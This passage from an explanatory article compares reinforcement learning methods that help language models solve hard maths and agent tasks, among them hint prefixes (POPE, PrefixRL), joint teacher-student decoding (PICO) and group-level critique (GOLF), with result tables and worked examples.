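|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
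| Copying full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Copying hints plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised pass@16 by almost 10 percentage points, or about 25 more problems solved within 16 attempts. Pass@1 rose by only 2 points, so the hints helped the model find more solutions, but it still couldn't produce most of them reliably.

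Hints helped much more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Without hints, pass@1 dropped to 2.2%. Some of this drop may have occurred because hard problems made up only a fifth of that training set, rather than because of interference. But with hints, pass@1 was 14.0% even though unhinted hard problems made up a smaller share, about 17%.

Copying full solutions was worse than training on the hard problems without solutions. Long training on the solutions made the model memorise them and left little variety for later exploration. Shorter training left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. Reinforcement learning after copying solved hardly any more problems than ordinary training. The simulated block-stacking arm also did badly when it cloned demonstrations before switching to reinforcement learning.

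This is consistent with the earlier finding that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve, because a stronger model's long answers are closer to how the model being trained already works than a short, polished human proof is.

Most of the improvement on AIME came from the extra easy problems, and adding hints to the largest training set made no real difference there. On HMMT, which is usually considered harder, adding hints to the same training set raised pass@1 by 3.4 points and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%. It makes sense that practice on hard problems would help most on a hard test, but each competition has only a few dozen problems.

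### Why the skill carries over

Practice with hints might not help once the hints are removed. An agent that always starts after the 27th door can learn the last three doors perfectly, but if it still guesses at the first 27, it will reach the last three from the start only about once in 134 million tries. Training on demonstrations deals with this by gradually moving the starting point backwards, while POPE uses the same hint throughout training.

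The researchers' explanation is that reasoning models, as well as continuing from a hint, check earlier steps, go back and restate the problem in their own words. A hinted attempt can therefore pass through lines of thought that the model could also reach without the hint. Once the model has learned to finish from there, an unhinted attempt only has to reach a similar line of thought.

To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints than it did under the usual instruction, but its pass@32 on the unhinted versions was lower.

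They also compared the two models' unhinted answers to a problem about the largest possible value of a sum. The hint had proposed a sequence in which each number is a small multiple of the one before. The model trained with the usual instruction considered making later numbers very small compared with earlier ones, which is close to that idea. The model trained not to restate hints set all the numbers equal and tried standard inequalities. This is only one problem, and the instruction not to restate hints may have affected more than backtracking, for example by teaching the model to skip steps it needs when it has no hint. But the experiment shows that a model can get better at using hints without getting equally better at working alone.

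POPE's results come from one small base model and from maths problems that already have written solutions. The model must also understand the hint well enough to build on it. The researchers expect hints may not be enough when a model lacks the necessary knowledge, in which case it might have to learn from the solution directly.

### Hints from the model's own successes

Hints can also come from the model itself, as in PrefixRL, which Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Reuse your FLOPs*. They sample the model's answers to each problem until one is correct, then use the opening of that answer as a hint. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the developer has to do this sampling only once and can also reuse successes from earlier training runs.

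They trained on 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts. For each problem, they cut one successful answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and used the opening parts as hints. They then trained on the three hinted versions of the problem and the original. As in POPE, the model never trained on the hint's tokens.

PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative, which trained the model to copy the successful answers before reinforcement learning, with about half the computation, including the computation used to find those answers. With the same amount of computation, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the training problems without hints was 45 percentage points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Hints from Qwen's answers helped Llama about as much as hints from its own.

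In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on versions of the problems with hints. Accuracy rose first on problems with hints about as long as those in training, then on problems with shorter hints, and eventually on problems without hints. When all the training hints were very long, accuracy without hints took longer to improve.

The model did more than absorb the strategy in the hint. On one problem, more than half of the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first almost 90% of the hinted answers did too. During training, the model used this theorem less, and a different approach, initially present in under 2% of answers, became more common. The same change appeared in its unhinted answers. Setlur and colleagues therefore argue that the model does more than join a learned ending to the opening from the hint. They think hinted and unhinted answers share internal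 representations, so learning from one changes the other. Backtracking could be part of the reason, which would make this compatible with POPE's explanation. The detailed evidence comes from only two problems and relies on counting keywords.

A solution to a related problem can also help. When the researchers trained a model on one problem while showing it a related problem with its solution, the model's pass@4 reached 63% on the first problem and 60% on the related one. Training on the first problem alone raised its pass@4 to only 18%, and showing it an unrelated example brought no such gain.

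The paper also proves that adding hinted versions doesn't change which policy is best on the original problems. The proof assumes that the hints come from correct answers and a single policy could produce all of those answers. The guarantee resembles the one for potential-based shaping, in that the guidance changes how the agent learns but not its goal.

PrefixRL can't start until the model has solved the problem once. If the success rate is one in a billion, as in the 30-step corridor, the hard part is finding that first success. A solution written by a person would make this search unnecessary.

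### Outside solutions inside the group

LUFFY, a method from 2025, adds outside solutions, typically written by human experts or stronger models, to the group of answers from which the model learns. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares LUFFY with its own method, using groups of seven answers from the model and one from outside. If the model's seven answers fail and the outside solution is correct, training makes the solution's tokens more likely. The model is still copying the solution, although the reward affects how strongly. *POPE* reports that attempts to train LUFFY on its hard problems with human solutions were unstable.

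Wang and colleagues developed PICO to produce a correct answer closer to what the model would have written itself. It uses joint decoding, in which a teacher and a student model choose each token together. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sees an expert solution, while the student, the model in training, sees only the problem. Joint decoding starts only when all eight of the student's answers fail.

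At each step, PICO samples the next token from those that are among both the student's 50 most likely tokens and the teacher's $k$ most likely, in proportion to the student's probabilities. It uses the smallest $k$, up to 20, for which these shared tokens account for at least 80% of the student's probability. If no such $k$ exists, PICO samples from the student alone.

Suppose the student gives four tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the teacher ranks them B, D, A, C. With $k=2$, the student can pick only B or D, and their combined probability of 35% is too low. With $k=3$, it can also pick A, which raises the total to 85%, and that is enough. The teacher has then only ruled out C, and the student picks A 59% of the time even though the teacher prefers B.

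Small restrictions like this add up over a whole answer. The average shift from the student's probabilities was about 0.06 to 0.10 per token, measured as KL divergence. At 0.06, the total for a 1,000-token answer is 60, so the student alone would be about $10^{26}$ times less likely to write that exact text. The student might still have reached the same result with different wording, so this figure doesn't measure how much harder the solution would have been to find.

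Joint decoding produced a correct answer for about 80% of the maths problems that the smaller student had failed on every attempt. For the larger student, the figure was 76%. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests and two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Outside material in the group | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 27.9% | 31.8% |
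| Prefix-RFT | opening of an expert solution, continued by the student | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| LUFFY | full expert solution | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| PICO | jointly written answer | 32.0% | 35.4% |

On the four maths tests, the smaller student averaged 37.2% with PICO and 33.8% when the teacher wrote the whole answer. This suggests that staying close to the student's own choices helps. Wang and colleagues also argue that hints can make a model dependent on them. Prefix-RFT's low scores are weak evidence that POPE or PrefixRL cause this dependence, because Setlur and colleagues class Prefix-RFT among methods that also copy the outside text.

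PICO's extra work increased the time per training step from 28 to 44 minutes. The share of groups the model could learn from rose from 57% to 92%, so the number of useful groups per minute was nearly the same as for GRPO. The accuracy comparison uses the same training settings for both methods, but not the same computing time. GRPO could have run about 50% more steps in the time PICO took.

The method also helped in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Joint decoding solved only 36% of the failed tasks, but the method still achieved a 79.1% success rate in unfamiliar settings, compared with 71.6% for GRPO.

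### Criticism that the model can act on

A written solution shows one way to succeed, while criticism can point out what went wrong in the model's own attempt. Suppose an agent guesses all 30 doors in the corridor and a critic names the first wrong one. The agent can keep every door before it, correct that door and guess the rest again. About half its guesses are wrong, so on average it needs 15 comments and succeeds on the 16th attempt. If it received only a score of 0 for each failure, it would need about a billion attempts.

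Critique-GRPO applies this kind of help to language model training. A critic describes the errors in a failed answer, the model writes a revised version, and training uses the revision as guidance. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extend this method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, GOLF, shows the model all its failed attempts together, each with its criticism, so the model can combine, for example, a good first step from one attempt with a good idea for the second step from another.

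In both methods, the model writes the improved answer itself. In GOLF's experiments on open-ended tasks such as conversation and creative writing, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the criticism and the rewards. In maths, the critic also saw the correct answer, which the student did not. For code, the feedback included error messages and failed tests.

GOLF adds a successful revision to the original group only when the group's average reward is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of answers. If each reward is 0 or 1, this happens only when every answer fails. The model then has to learn to write the revision without seeing the criticism. This is difficult because some of the revision's tokens may be likely only when the model sees the criticism.

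To deal with this, GOLF uses a formula from LUFFY. Let $u$ be a token's probability without the criticism divided by its probability with it. Ordinarily, an update would have a weight proportional to $u$. GOLF replaces $u$ in the objective with $u/(u+0.1)$, which makes the weight

$$\frac{0.1\,u}{(u+0.1)^2}$$

For a token that is equally likely with or without the criticism, $u$ is 1 and the weight is 0.083. For a token that is 100 times less likely without the criticism, $u$ is 0.01 and the weight is also 0.083. Without the change, the second token would count only a hundredth as much as the first, although it may contain what the criticism contributed.

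| Model and test | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, AIME 2024 | 42.7% | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, AIME 2025 | 35.4% | 35.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B, AIME 2024 | 55.1% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B, AIME 2025 | 38.0% | 37.9% | 41.7% |

Criticism of single answers hardly helped the larger model, while GOLF improved that model's scores by 3 to 4 points. Removing the other failed attempts from the revision prompt lowered average maths performance by 6.6%, and removing the criticism lowered it by 4.9%. On open-ended tasks, removing the criticism had the larger effect, lowering performance by 18.9%, compared with 12.2% for removing the other failed attempts.

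On those open-ended tasks, Huang and colleagues report that GOLF needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps than a method using only scores. However, each step takes more computation, because the model writes a second group of answers and the judge writes criticism. With the Llama model, GOLF averaged 9.3 points more than Critique-GRPO, but the lead falls to 5.9 points without one measure that adjusts for answer length.

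Adding revisions to the group worked 37% better on open-ended tasks than training the model to copy them, and adding them only when the model was struggling worked better than always adding them. GOLF also trains the model to revise its answers. In a later test with checklists to guide revision, the Llama model met every requirement in 57% of cases, compared with 43% after ordinary GRPO. Training a model to revise could therefore make a person's written advice more useful after training as well.

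OpenClaw-RL learns from users' replies. A user who writes "keep the original file names" is rejecting what the agent did and explaining what to do instead, so the reply contains both a score and advice. It also takes no extra annotation time if the user would have written it anyway. But users write to get their own tasks done, not to train the agent. Some will give up without replying, and others will change their minds or ask for something that suits only them. A reply can suggest a behaviour the agent has never tried, but only if the user thinks of it.
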